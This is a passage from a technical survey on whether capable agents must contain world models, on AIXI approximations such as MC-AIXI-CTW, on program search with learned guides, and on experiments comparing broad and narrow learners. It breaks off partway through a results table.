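A robot that always makes the best choice switches from right to left at $k=7$. Richens and colleagues estimate $p$ as $k-\tfrac12$ divided by the number of pulls, which gives 0.65 for 10 pulls. A robot with $\delta=0.5$ may choose an option that is half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. More pulls give a more accurate estimate.

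The same procedure works for every combination of state, action and outcome. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate $\hat P$ for a transition with probability $P$ is at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each pull adds two subgoals, so 100 pulls correspond to a depth of 201. For $P=0.7$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is then at most 0.048. An agent with $\delta=0.9$, which may do only a tenth as well as the best possible agent, has the same bound if it maintains that level over 900 pulls. So even a poor agent must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster, as $\delta/\sqrt n+1/n$.

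The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the lever works once in a thousand pulls, an error of 0.003, three times the true probability, is within the bound for 100 pulls and $\delta=0.1$. On the goals above, the robot makes the same choices whether $p$ is 0.001 or zero.

An agent that handles only one-step goals, meaning goals about the next state, needs no world model. It only needs to know which action is best. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices don't reveal any bound on the transition probabilities. For example, if pulling and pushing a lever are equally likely to open a gate, either choice is perfect, whether the gate opens 1% of the time or 99%.

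### The test on trained agents

For their experiment, Richens and colleagues used a simpler method that compares a run of successes with a run of failures. In the lever example, we could offer the robot a choice between ten openings in a row and $k$ failures in a row. With $p=0.7$, ten openings in a row have a probability of 2.8%, two failures 9% and three failures 2.7%. A perfect robot therefore chooses the failures when $k$ is 2 and the openings when $k$ is 3, which implies that $p$ lies between 0.698 and 0.755. With a run of 100 openings, the range narrows to 0.698 to 0.703.

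The test environment was randomly generated, with 20 states and 5 actions, and each action had at most five possible outcomes. Richens and colleagues trained groups of ten agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. They then recovered each agent's model from its choices and measured the average error:

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
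|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every level of experience and every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because their average performance was good. The error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret was at most 4%.

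Some of the remaining error probably came from the agents rather than the method. Ten thousand random steps give about 100 tries of each action in each state, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries produces an average error of about 0.03.

The agents in this experiment had learned explicit models and used them to plan, but the recovery method had no access to those models. The test therefore shows that an agent's existing model can be recovered from its choices, not that an agent designed without a model would acquire one.

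### Randomness, hidden states and memory

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that make some choices at random. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for its first step does at least half as well as the best agent on every left-or-right goal, yet its choices reveal nothing about the gate. The error bound is also larger: with $p=0.7$, 100 pulls and $\delta=0.2$, it is 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that makes no random choices.

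The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the state. A blindfolded robot that moves at random will eventually pull the lever ten times, so it can still do as well as possible on the goals above if it chooses the likelier alternative at the start, which requires knowing $p$. This argument depends on the goals concerning the actual state of the gate, so that the robot may succeed without ever finding out that it has, and on there being no penalty for taking a long time. If the goals concerned only what the robot observes, and everything looked the same to it, the robot could do as well as possible without knowing $p$.

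Cifuentes also shows that deterministic agents need to be competent only on goals with two alternatives, such as a run of openings or a run of failures. The error is then of order $\log n/n$.

An agent may also need memory when its current view doesn't show everything that matters. Engineers have long known that an agent can act optimally if it keeps a belief state, a probability for each hidden state given everything it has seen and done. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also proves that a good agent must keep something of this kind, to the extent that its tasks require it.

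In the proof, the agent receives a fixed sequence of actions and bets on whether a particular observation will follow. Its regret is the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. If the observation has a probability of 0.9 and the agent bets against it a fraction $w$ of the time, its regret is $0.89\,w$. An agent with low regret therefore rarely bets on the less likely outcome, except when the probability is close to 0.5 and either bet would succeed about equally often.

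Suppose a robot comes to a junction that always looks the same, after passing either a red light or a green one. After red, the door on the left opens 90% of the time, and after green, 10%. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it makes the same bet, and its average regret is about 0.44 whichever way it bets. If such bets make up a tenth of its tasks, its average regret over all tasks is at least 0.044. A robot with lower average regret must therefore remember which light it passed. Nayebi derives a similar result for conditions that change over time. If the same question has opposite answers under two regimes, an agent with low enough regret must track which regime it is in.

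These bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi recovers its value by having the agent choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, a perfect agent's choices give the probabilities with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05. If the agent's average regret is 0.01, the error is at most 0.15.

Nayebi also describes a result on "informational modularity". When an agent's tests fall into separate families and its average regret is low, its memory must keep the distinctions relevant to each family. This doesn't imply that the agent has separate modules, since a single undivided network could keep all the distinctions. The result is also weak for rare families, as Li and Teng's bounds are for tasks that are rare in training. For example, if an agent has an average regret of 0.01 on bets with 90% odds and a family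 makes up half its tests, the chance of drawing two situations that its memory doesn't distinguish, together with a test from that family that exposes the confusion, is at most 4.5%. If the family makes up 1% of the tests, the result gives no guarantee.

### Changed environments and causal models

In all these results, the environment's rules stay fixed. An agent that also copes with changes to those rules needs to know more. For example, a doctor might judge patients' risk from their symptoms, knowing from records that infection and fever often occur together but not which causes the other. The doctor may not need to know this while the patients stay similar. But to judge risk on a new ward where everyone has taken a drug that lowers fever, the doctor must know that the drug leaves the infection in place.

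*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general version of this point. It describes the environment with a causal graph, which shows which variables directly influence which others, and the probabilities of those influences. A local change alters one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value or adding noise. The agent knows what has changed and must choose well without retraining. In almost all environments, the best choices under every mixture of local changes are enough to work out the graph and the probabilities for all variables that affect the agent's success.

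The proof depends on finding the mixture at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose a drug makes an unknown share of patients drowsy, and a doctor has to guess whether a patient on the drug is drowsy or alert. We tell the doctor that a fraction $r$ of the patients, picked at random, have also taken a stimulant that makes anyone fully alert. If the guess switches from "drowsy" to "alert" at $r=0.375$, the two states must be equally likely at that point. Only the 62.5% of patients who didn't take the stimulant can be drowsy, so the unknown share is $0.5/0.625=0.8$.

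If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to its regret, and some weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse: an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to keep its regret low under such changes. The theorem holds for almost all environments, with exceptions only for finely tuned ones, such as one in which a variable affects the spread of an outcome but never its average. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnosis, though they expect they could extend it to decisions that do, such as treatment.

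Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. An agent can plan for any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other.

Nayebi shows that even an exact model of what each action does can leave counterfactual questions open. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% with a drug and 50% without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise stay ill and harm everyone who would otherwise recover. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it only in the first case.

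### Objections to the theorems

One objection is that an agent may contain this information without using it as a model. A table that lists the right first step for every $k$ would pass the lever test, and we could calculate $p$ from it, but the table makes no predictions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with one. The term "world model" is also loose. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly.

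A table is much less plausible for an agent that meets the condition on all goals. By Cifuentes's count, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical table could list a move for each. A compact agent has to compute its moves. Planning with a model is an obvious way to do that, but nobody has proved that it is the only way.

Evidence that an agent uses a model has to come from the agent's internal workings. Richens and Everitt cite a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match.

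The theorems also assume that the agent is already competent and do not address how hard that competence is to acquire. They would apply equally if an engineer or evolution had supplied the agent's model. They therefore concern the range of things an agent can do, with only indirect implications for the range it can learn to do. To reach low regret in many environments, a learner must be able to acquire an accurate model of each one. Richens and colleagues conclude that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning the model.

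Learning to predict an environment's transitions may be impossible with any feasible amount of computation. For example, if a pseudorandom function of some switches determined whether a gate opens, no efficient learner could learn to predict it. A more common obstacle is the number of states, since 90 yes-or-no features already give about $10^{27}$. A feasible learner has to use some structure in the environment that lets a small model cover many transitions, and the theorems don't identify that structure.

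Real agents may also fail the regret condition, which applies to every goal up to a given depth, as the agents in the experiment did. Nayebi replaces it with a condition on average regret and proves that the average error of the recovered model is still bounded. Part of the bound shrinks with more trials, but the rest doesn't shrink and is at least as large as the average regret.

Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test. So how broad a human-level agent's model must be depends on how varied human tasks are.

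| What the agent must have | Conditions of the proof | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A model of transition probabilities | Success close to the best possible on multi-step goals, in a finite, unchanging environment where the agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other | That the agent plans with the model |
| The same model, with random choices or hidden states | A failure rate below one half, goals about actual states, and no penalty for slowness | That the agent needs the model when its goals concern only observations |
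| Memory of what is no longer visible | Low average regret on bets where situations that look alike call for opposite answers | That the agent remembers anything its tasks don't reward |
| A causal model | Low regret under all known local changes, in almost any environment that the agent's decisions don't affect | That the agent needs the whole model to cope with fewer changes |
| Separate internal modules | None known | That the agent needs them at all |

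## Experiments with small universal agents and program search

Nobody can run AIXI, but engineers can separately replace the two parts of its formula, the mixture of world models and the search through possible futures. Several researchers have built agents this way and tested them in small games. Others have searched for programs directly, or trained neural networks to predict the output of random programs. Each method gives up some of AIXI's generality to make the computation feasible.

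### How MC-AIXI-CTW works

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, describe what they call the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, records its actions, observations and rewards as one long string of bits. AIXI averages over all programs, but this agent averages over prediction suffix trees. A tree of this kind looks at the last bit, then perhaps the one before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf. Each leaf counts which bits came next on earlier occasions. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the leaf's probability that the next bit is 1 is

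$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

Four ones and no zeros give 0.9.

The agent doesn't know in advance how far back it needs to look. Context-tree weighting, a prediction method from the 1990s, solves this by averaging over every tree up to a maximum depth, with less weight on larger trees. For each context $n$ (a particular run of recent bits), it computes

$$P_n=\tfrac12\,C_n+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}.$$

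$C_n$ is the probability that the counting rule gives to all the bits that have followed this context. $P_{n0}$ and $P_{n1}$ are the equivalents of $P_n$ for the two contexts that reach one bit further back. Half the weight therefore goes to using this context alone and half to using longer ones. At the maximum depth, $P_n$ equals $C_n$.

Suppose the maximum depth is one and the agent has seen 010101010. The first bit serves only as context for the second. A tree that ignores context counts four zeros and four ones in the remaining eight bits, and gives them a probability of about 0.0011. A tree that uses the previous bit as context counts a 1 after every 0 and a 0 after every 1, and gives the same eight bits a probability of about 0.075. That is 70 times as high, so this tree now holds nearly 99% of the weight. The mixture gives the next bit an 89% chance of being 1.

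There are five trees of depth two or less, and 458,330 of depth five or less. In several games the agent used a maximum depth of 96, and the number of possible trees then has about $10^{28}$ digits. Each new bit still requires updating only the 97 contexts on one path through the tree, because the formula reuses the results for shorter and longer contexts. The agent also keeps a separate set of trees for each bit of an observation, so it can learn that some parts of the observation matter and others don't.

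The planning half of AIXI needs a similar shortcut. In a version of the video game Pacman, the largest test, each move adds 2 bits of action, 16 of observation and 8 of reward. Examining every encoded sequence four moves ahead would mean considering $2^{104}$ futures, about 20,000 times the feasible budget of $10^{27}$ operations. MC-AIXI-CTW instead samples a few hundred or a few thousand futures from its own model. It builds them into a tree, and at each point in the tree it tries the action $a$ with the highest value of

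$$\frac{\hat V(a)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T_a}}.$$

$\hat V(a)$ is the average total reward in the futures that began with $a$. Dividing it by $m(\beta-\alpha)$, where $m$ is the number of moves ahead and $\beta-\alpha$ is the range of possible rewards, puts it on a fixed scale. $T$ counts the visits to this point and $T_a$ counts how often the agent chose $a$ there, so the second term favors actions the agent has seldom tried. $C$ sets the strength of that preference. The agent simulates random moves beyond the edge of the tree. The estimates approach the exact answer as the number of samples grows, and the agent can stop at any time and take the best action found so far.

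### Scores in nine games

Veness and colleagues tested the agent in nine games without telling it the rules. For eight of them, they reported the resources it needed for optimal or nearly optimal play. They let the agent explore first, then switched exploration off and averaged its reward over 5,000 moves:

| Game | Moves of experience | Simulated futures per move | Search time per move | Average reward per move |
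|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

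The search times are for a workstation with eight processor cores. In each of these games, the agent did at least as well as two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever those could run.

Rock-paper-scissors needs both learning and planning. The opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper, which is certain to win. This earns 0.25 per move on average, and the agent scored the same. A simpler planner that used the same learned model but built no search tree scored 0.20.

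Planning mattered most in the extended tiger game. The player sits on a chair facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Listening works only while the player is seated, and it gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. The player must stand up before opening a door. MC-AIXI-CTW averaged a reward of 3.97 per move, while the simpler planner averaged -0.97. In most of the other games the two planners scored almost the same, which Veness and colleagues attribute to their modest choice of games.

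The agent needed a lot of experience for such small problems. Kuhn poker uses three cards, and the player has six possible observations and two actions, so five million moves are enough to try each combination about 400,000 times. Comparing the agent with people isn't entirely fair, since a person would be told the rules and would already know what a card game is. But a human-level learner must also learn as quickly as people do, and this agent had no way to use an explanation of the rules.

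Pacman was much harder. The maze has 17 × 17 cells, and Veness and colleagues put the number of possible game states at $10^{60}$. The agent could detect only the walls around it, whether food or ghosts were in its line of sight, whether food was nearby, and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Its score rose with both experience and the number of simulated futures.

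Its short memory may explain the trouble in corridors. Each move takes 26 bits, so its 96-bit context covers fewer than four moves. The search also looked only four moves ahead, so food further away had little effect on the plan.

### What the agent gave up

MC-AIXI-CTW is less general than AIXI mainly because its context is limited. AIXI can consider any computable rule about its whole history, but MC-AIXI-CTW can use only recent bits, and it learns about each context separately. If the next bit were the parity of the last 20 bits, a suffix tree would need all $2^{20}$ leaves, more than a million, and the agent would have to visit each one before it could predict well there, even though a program of a few instructions can express the same rule. Support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel have the same difficulty with parity, although they measure similarity differently.

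Veness and colleagues expect their agent to need a prohibitive amount of experience whenever only a large tree predicts well, and they think it unrealistic to use the agent on real images or sound. A black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels contains 10,000 bits, so a context of 96 bits would cover less than 1% of it.

The agent's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate if the rules of the environment never change, the next observation depends only on a fixed number of recent moves, no mistake is irreversible, and the agent's context is deep enough. Their average squared error then shrinks roughly as $\log t/t$ after $t$ moves. Veness and colleagues also argue that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible under these conditions, although they admit that this argument isn't completely rigorous. In practice, they also had to make the agent take random actions at first.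 AIXI would work out when exploring is worthwhile, but this agent plans only a few moves ahead, and the benefits of exploring often come later than that.

They also chose the context depth and horizon separately for each game, with depths from 32 to 96 bits and horizons from 2 to 12 moves. The learning method was the same for every game, but someone who knew the games had decided in advance how much memory and foresight the agent would have in each one.

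Agents like MC-AIXI-CTW may not count as approximations of the ideal at all. Young cites a 2018 finding by Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. MC-AIXI-CTW keeps the theory's form, a weighted mixture that favors simple models, but its guarantees hold only for its own smaller class of models.

### Hand-built models in AIXIjs

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) demonstrates AIXI and several of its variants in a web browser, mostly in mazes between 5 × 5 and 10 × 10 tiles. One or more tiles hold a dispenser that gives a large reward at random intervals, and the agent sees only whether the neighbouring tiles are walls. Aslanides wanted the agents to solve a maze within about a hundred moves and judged that context-tree weighting would take too long, so he gave them less general models with knowledge of mazes built in.

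The obvious approach, listing every possible maze and letting the agent rule them out, takes too much memory or computation even for small mazes. If each tile is either empty or a wall, there are $2^{36}$ mazes of 6 × 6 tiles, about 70 billion, which is too many for a laptop's memory. For 10 × 10 tiles there are $2^{100}$, and checking each one with a single operation would take more than a thousand times the feasible number of operations.

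Aslanides tried two ways around this. The first model is given the layout of the maze and the fact that it contains exactly one dispenser, so it only has to infer where the dispenser is. It needs at most one hypothesis per tile, and a single reward is enough to identify the location. But it handles small changes to the problem poorly. With five dispensers and 70 possible positions, it would need 12 million hypotheses.

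The second model starts without a map and keeps separate probabilities for each tile being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. A 10 × 10 maze then takes 400 numbers instead of $2^{100}$ hypotheses. This model can represent any number of dispensers and learn how often each one gives a reward. It needs so few numbers because it treats the tiles as independent, which is false when there is only one dispenser. Finding that dispenser doesn't lower the agent's estimate that other tiles contain one, so it keeps exploring. In the experiments, it collected less reward than the agent with the first model.

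Some results concerned the agents' goals and how they chose actions, rather than their models. Two agents rewarded for unpredictable observations became "hooked on noise" and stopped exploring, because a random signal never becomes predictable. A third, rewarded for how much its beliefs changed, explored normally. Another agent always acted on the simplest hypothesis that the evidence had not ruled out. It searched efficiently when the environment was deterministic and one of the simplest hypotheses was true, but it failed when rewards were random, probably because no run of failures can rule out the presence of a dispenser that gives rewards only some of the time.

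Small worlds are good for finding faults like these, because the experimenter knows what the best agent would do and can tell which component failed. They are less useful for estimating how much computation a human-level learner would need. In AIXIjs the models had between 5 and 100 hypotheses, and Aslanides could include the true one because he had designed the maze. Nobody can write such a list for learning a trade or a language. Even the 10 × 10 maze was computationally feasible only because someone had noticed that it could be described tile by tile, and a more general learner would have to discover that kind of structure itself.

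### Genetic programming on textbook exercises

Genetic programming searches a much wider space than that of suffix trees, since its candidate programs can contain loops and memory. In 2015 Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector assembled a standard set of test problems for genetic programming, using 29 exercises from introductory programming courses. The exercises include finding the median of three numbers, counting the odd numbers in a list and scoring a word in Scrabble. The learner receives sample inputs with their correct outputs and must produce a program that also works on new inputs.

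Helmuth and Spector ran their own system, PushGP, 100 times on each of 29 beginner exercises, testing up to about 300,000 candidate programs per run. It solved 22 of the exercises at least once. It usually succeeded at finding the smallest of four numbers, but on more than half of the exercises it solved, it failed in at least three-quarters of the runs. It never produced a correct program for translating words into Pig Latin. Each run started from random programs, so it could not build on earlier exercises as a student would.

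Selection still gets much further than blind search. Suppose the language has 64 instructions and the shortest solution uses ten of them. Trying 300,000 programs in order of length would cover only those with up to about three instructions. Evolution can reach the ten-instruction solution if each step toward it improves the score.

The search stalls when several changes help only in combination. If the next improvement needs three particular instructions together, a random choice of three is right once in $64^3=262{,}144$ attempts, which is almost the whole budget of a run. It takes even longer if the instructions must also go in a particular place. Meanwhile, programs with slightly better scores replace the rest of the population, and any useful parts of the replaced programs are lost.

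In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Ray Solomonoff proposed keeping those parts. He compared them to discarded scientific theories, which scientists take apart to build new ones. He expected that a large and varied stock of imperfect programs would make premature convergence on one type of solution unlikely, but he reported no experiment on this.

### Search with a learned guide

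Solomonoff's main proposal was to learn which programs to try first. His system solves a sequence of problems and keeps a probability distribution over programs, which it updates after each success. If a solution has probability $p$ and takes time $t$ to generate and test, Levin search finds it in a time of about

$$\frac{t}{p}.$$

Any regularity that the system learns from old solutions raises $p$ for new ones that share it. Solomonoff calculates that compressing solutions to half their length replaces $p$ with its square root. Finding a 100-bit program that takes $10^6$ steps to test would then require about $10^{21}$ operations, well within the feasible budget, instead of $10^{36}$.

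The difficulty was learning the distribution. Solomonoff considered a fast text-compression method that predicts each symbol from the few before it. He noted that a good guide would also have to recognise useful subroutines and when to use them, which was easy to specify in theory but hard to do quickly. Language models trained on large amounts of code now do much of this. They can read a half-finished program and comments on its purpose, then suggest a change that a programmer might make.

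In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with evolutionary search. The user supplies a starting program and an automatic test that returns a score. The models read some of the best programs so far and propose edits, the test scores the results, and the better programs join the pool that the models draw from next. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and the method also works on blocks of larger matrices. The previous best general method, from Volker Strassen's 1969 work, took 49. AlphaEvolve's method was new, so the models can't have copied it from their training data.

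DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve needed thousands of proposals, while its predecessor, FunSearch, had used millions. AlphaEvolve's results got worse when the developers used only a small language model or removed the evolutionary loop. In September 2025 the company Sakana AI announced a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, which needed about 150 candidates to improve slightly on AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles in a square.

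Solomonoff's formula explains how such small numbers can be enough. In the example above, three instructions that had to change together took about 262,000 random attempts. If a language model proposes the right three once in a hundred tries, the same step takes about a hundred attempts. These counts leave out the large amount of computation needed to train the model, but it is trained once and can then be used on many problems.

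The guide helps only where its training is relevant. If a problem has nothing in common with existing code, $p$ can be lower than under random search, because the model spends its attempts on familiar ideas. To keep every program reachable, a designer can reserve a small share of the attempts for random edits. AlphaEvolve also needs a test that scores partial progress automatically. Such tests exist for packing circles and making programs faster. They are much harder to write for teaching a class or settling a quarrel, which educated adults also learn to do.

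### Networks trained on random programs

Other experiments try to train a network to do universal prediction. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generate random programs, run them on a simple universal computer, and train networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. Each program is in effect a new task. Since the network never sees the program, it has to learn to infer a pattern from the output so far. Its weights stay fixed after training, so any further adaptation is in-context learning.

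Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that this method converges to Solomonoff induction in the limit. For a given maximum program length, running time and output length, the frequencies in the data approach a computable version of Solomonoff's distribution as the number of samples grows. Raising all three limits brings that version closer to the original. The proof assumes that the network can represent the distribution and that training finds the right weights, which Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic.

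Random bits rarely make an interesting program. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore draw programs from an uneven distribution, which yields 137 times as many interesting ones in their programming language, BrainPhoque. They prove that the method remains universal under mild conditions, mainly that every program can still be drawn. In effect, using the uneven distribution means choosing a different reference machine.

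They couldn't compare a network with Solomonoff's predictor directly, because nobody can compute its predictions. So they also trained networks on data from random suffix trees up to 24 levels deep, for which context-tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. They tested small, medium and large versions of several designs, including the Transformer, which today's language models use, and the LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence step by step and updates a fixed-size memory. On 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, larger networks did better in every design, and the large Transformer and large LSTM matched the optimal predictor. The LSTMs also predicted well on sequences four times as long.

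This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a network that behaves like an average over an enormous class of models. However, MC-AIXI-CTW uses the same kind of class, and an efficient method for computing that average exactly already existed. The evidence is weaker for data generated by random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues report that large Transformers trained on such data applied what they had learned to other tasks, and that performance improved with size. They take this as a sign that the networks had learned reusable patterns.

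Sampling programs doesn't avoid the computation needed to search them. At $10^6$ steps per program, a particular 70-bit program would appear only about once even if sampling used the whole feasible budget. To do better than a list of examples, the network has to learn methods that many programs share, such as detecting repetition or counting. It can then handle long programs it has never seen, if they consist of familiar parts. These methods don't help with a program that follows an unfamiliar rule, and Li and Teng show that a predictor with a very low average loss can still do very badly on such programs.

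Li and Teng's argument for adding data on rare kinds of task also applies here. They think mixing the output of random programs into real training data may improve predictions on some important tasks.

### Pretraining without natural data

Most random programs produce poor training data even when they print something. Many print trivial output, and others print output that a learner with limited computation cannot distinguish from noise. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) replaces random sampling with a generator network that learns which programs to propose. A second network, the learner, trains on the bytes those programs print. Both networks start with random weights, and neither trains on natural data.

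The generator learns by reinforcement, becoming more likely to make proposals similar to those that earned a high reward. The reward is higher when training on a new sequence would move the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. Trivial sequences would cause almost no change because the learner already predicts them, and noise would cause changes with no consistent direction. High rewards therefore go to programs that the learner can't yet predict but is making progress on, and the material gets harder as the learner improves.

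The learner's predictions on several kinds of natural data improved predictably with more computation, although it had trained on none of them. It also learned new tasks from examples in its input, without changing its weights. So at least some of what helps with natural data can be learned from computation alone. This supports the idea that natural data and short programs share some structure, which a broad learner can use across many subjects.

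The learner can't have acquired facts through self-play. Running a program in isolation wouldn't be expected to reveal the vocabulary of Portuguese or the side effects of a drug, and the theorem by Ebtekar and colleagues limits how much information about such data any short procedure can produce. Self-play can at most supply skill at finding patterns, which should reduce how much natural data a learner needs afterwards. To measure that reduction, one could train two networks with the same architecture on the same natural text, one after self-play and one from random weights, with the same total computation, and compare how quickly each learns an unfamiliar subject.

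## Experiments comparing broad and narrow learners

A fair test of generality would compare a broader learner with a narrower one, giving both the same data and computation. The history of the field doesn't provide such a test. Ebtekar and colleagues recount that in computer vision, networks that assumed only a little about images overtook hand-designed features, and networks that assume even less have since largely replaced those earlier networks. But training sets and computing budgets grew over the same years, so we can't tell from this history how much of the gain came from breadth. Controlled experiments are better at isolating the effect of breadth, although few change breadth alone.

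### Memory

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the kind of memory they need. Finding the parity of a string needs only one bit of memory, however long the string is. Reversing a string needs enough memory to hold all of it, but a stack is enough because the last symbol stored is the first one needed. Writing the string out twice needs memory that the machine can reread from the beginning, such as a tape.

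To find out whether neural networks follow this order in practice, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 of them on 15 tasks. Three of the designs differed mainly in memory. Each had a recurrent network of 256 units, which reads one symbol at a time. One design had nothing more, another added a stack, and another added a tape. LSTMs and Transformers took the same tests. All the networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and then faced strings of 41 to 500, where a memorised pattern would probably fail. The scores give the percentage of output symbols that the best run got right:

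| Task | Recurrent network | With a stack | With a tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Reversing a string | 62 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 62 |
| Duplicating a string | 50 | 53 | 100 | 58 | 53 |
| Binary addition | 50 | 53 | 100 | 56 | 54 |
| Binary multiplication | 50 | 53 | 59 | 53 | 52 |
| Sorting | 28 | 78 | 71 | 99 | 92 |

Guessing scores 20% on sorting and 50% on the other tasks.

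Extra memory let the recurrent networks learn harder tasks and did not hurt their performance on the easiest ones. On parity, for example, the networks with a stack never stored anything on it. On sorting, however, LSTMs beat both of the designs with more flexible memory, because sorting only requires counting how often each symbol occurs, which LSTMs do well.

However, besides giving its network memory, the tape included a command that jumps by exactly the length of the input, which is convenient for copying a string. The designers had therefore supplied a helpful assumption, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the tape.

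Plain recurrent networks and Transformers are Turing-complete in theory, given unlimited numerical precision and time. Here they failed on most of the harder tasks, and more training data didn't help. The Transformers probably failed because of the codes that mark each symbol's position. Positions beyond 40 had codes that never appeared in training, and a Transformer's internal activity on strings of 150 symbols looked quite different from its activity on strings of 40. Transformers are much faster to train, though, because they process all the symbols of a training string in parallel, while a recurrent network has to process them one at a time.

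### Written-out steps

The Transformers in this table had to compute their answers in a single pass through five layers. Today's language models can write down intermediate results and read them back. To find the parity of 0110, a model can write the running parity after each bit (0, 1, 0, 0). Each step then depends only on the previous result and one new bit.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that writing intermediate steps lets Transformers solve more problems. If the number of steps can grow in proportion to the input's length, a Transformer can handle every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory. If it can grow as any fixed power of that length, Transformers can solve exactly the problems that have polynomial-time solutions. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*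 (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues trained small Transformers on tasks such as working out the result of many reshufflings in a row. Writing intermediate steps greatly raised accuracy, especially in networks with few layers.

The networks in that experiment saw correct steps during training, which gave them extra information as well as extra memory. The proofs concern what a Transformer can represent, and don't show that training on short strings will produce a method that works on long ones. Writing out steps also takes more computation, because each symbol requires another pass through the network. A 500-bit parity problem takes about 500 passes instead of one. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) also point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a model can reread only as much text as its input window holds. A human-level learner needs some way to store results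 and come back to them, though it doesn't need unlimited memory.

### Variety of training tasks

Training on more tasks can also make a learner broader. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues turned MNIST, a dataset for recognizing handwritten digits, into thousands of tasks. For each task, they chose a random formula for mixing the pixels of every image and shuffled the labels among the digits, so that every 3 might be labeled 7. A Transformer then read a series of images and labels from one task and predicted the label of the next image. During testing, any improvement within a series was in-context learning.

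With few training tasks, the network memorised them. It labelled the first image of a familiar task about as well as the last, and it failed on new tasks. With more tasks, it used the early examples to recognise which familiar task it was facing. A large enough network trained on at least 8,192 tasks began to learn new tasks from their examples. It could learn to sort pictures of clothing, although it had trained only on digits. An ordinary network that saw one image at a time never began to learn new tasks this way, and the number of tasks it could fit grew only in proportion to its size.

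Kirsch and colleagues compared several learners after 99 examples of a new task. The Transformer and the other two in-context learners had trained only on digits. The figures are percentages of correct answers on the hundredth image, where guessing would score 10%:

| Learner | Digits | Clothing | Photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the new task | 70 | 51 | 15 | 10 |
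| In-context learner with built-in symmetries | 79 | 68 | 24 | 17 |
| LSTM | 25 | 28 | 12 | 11 |
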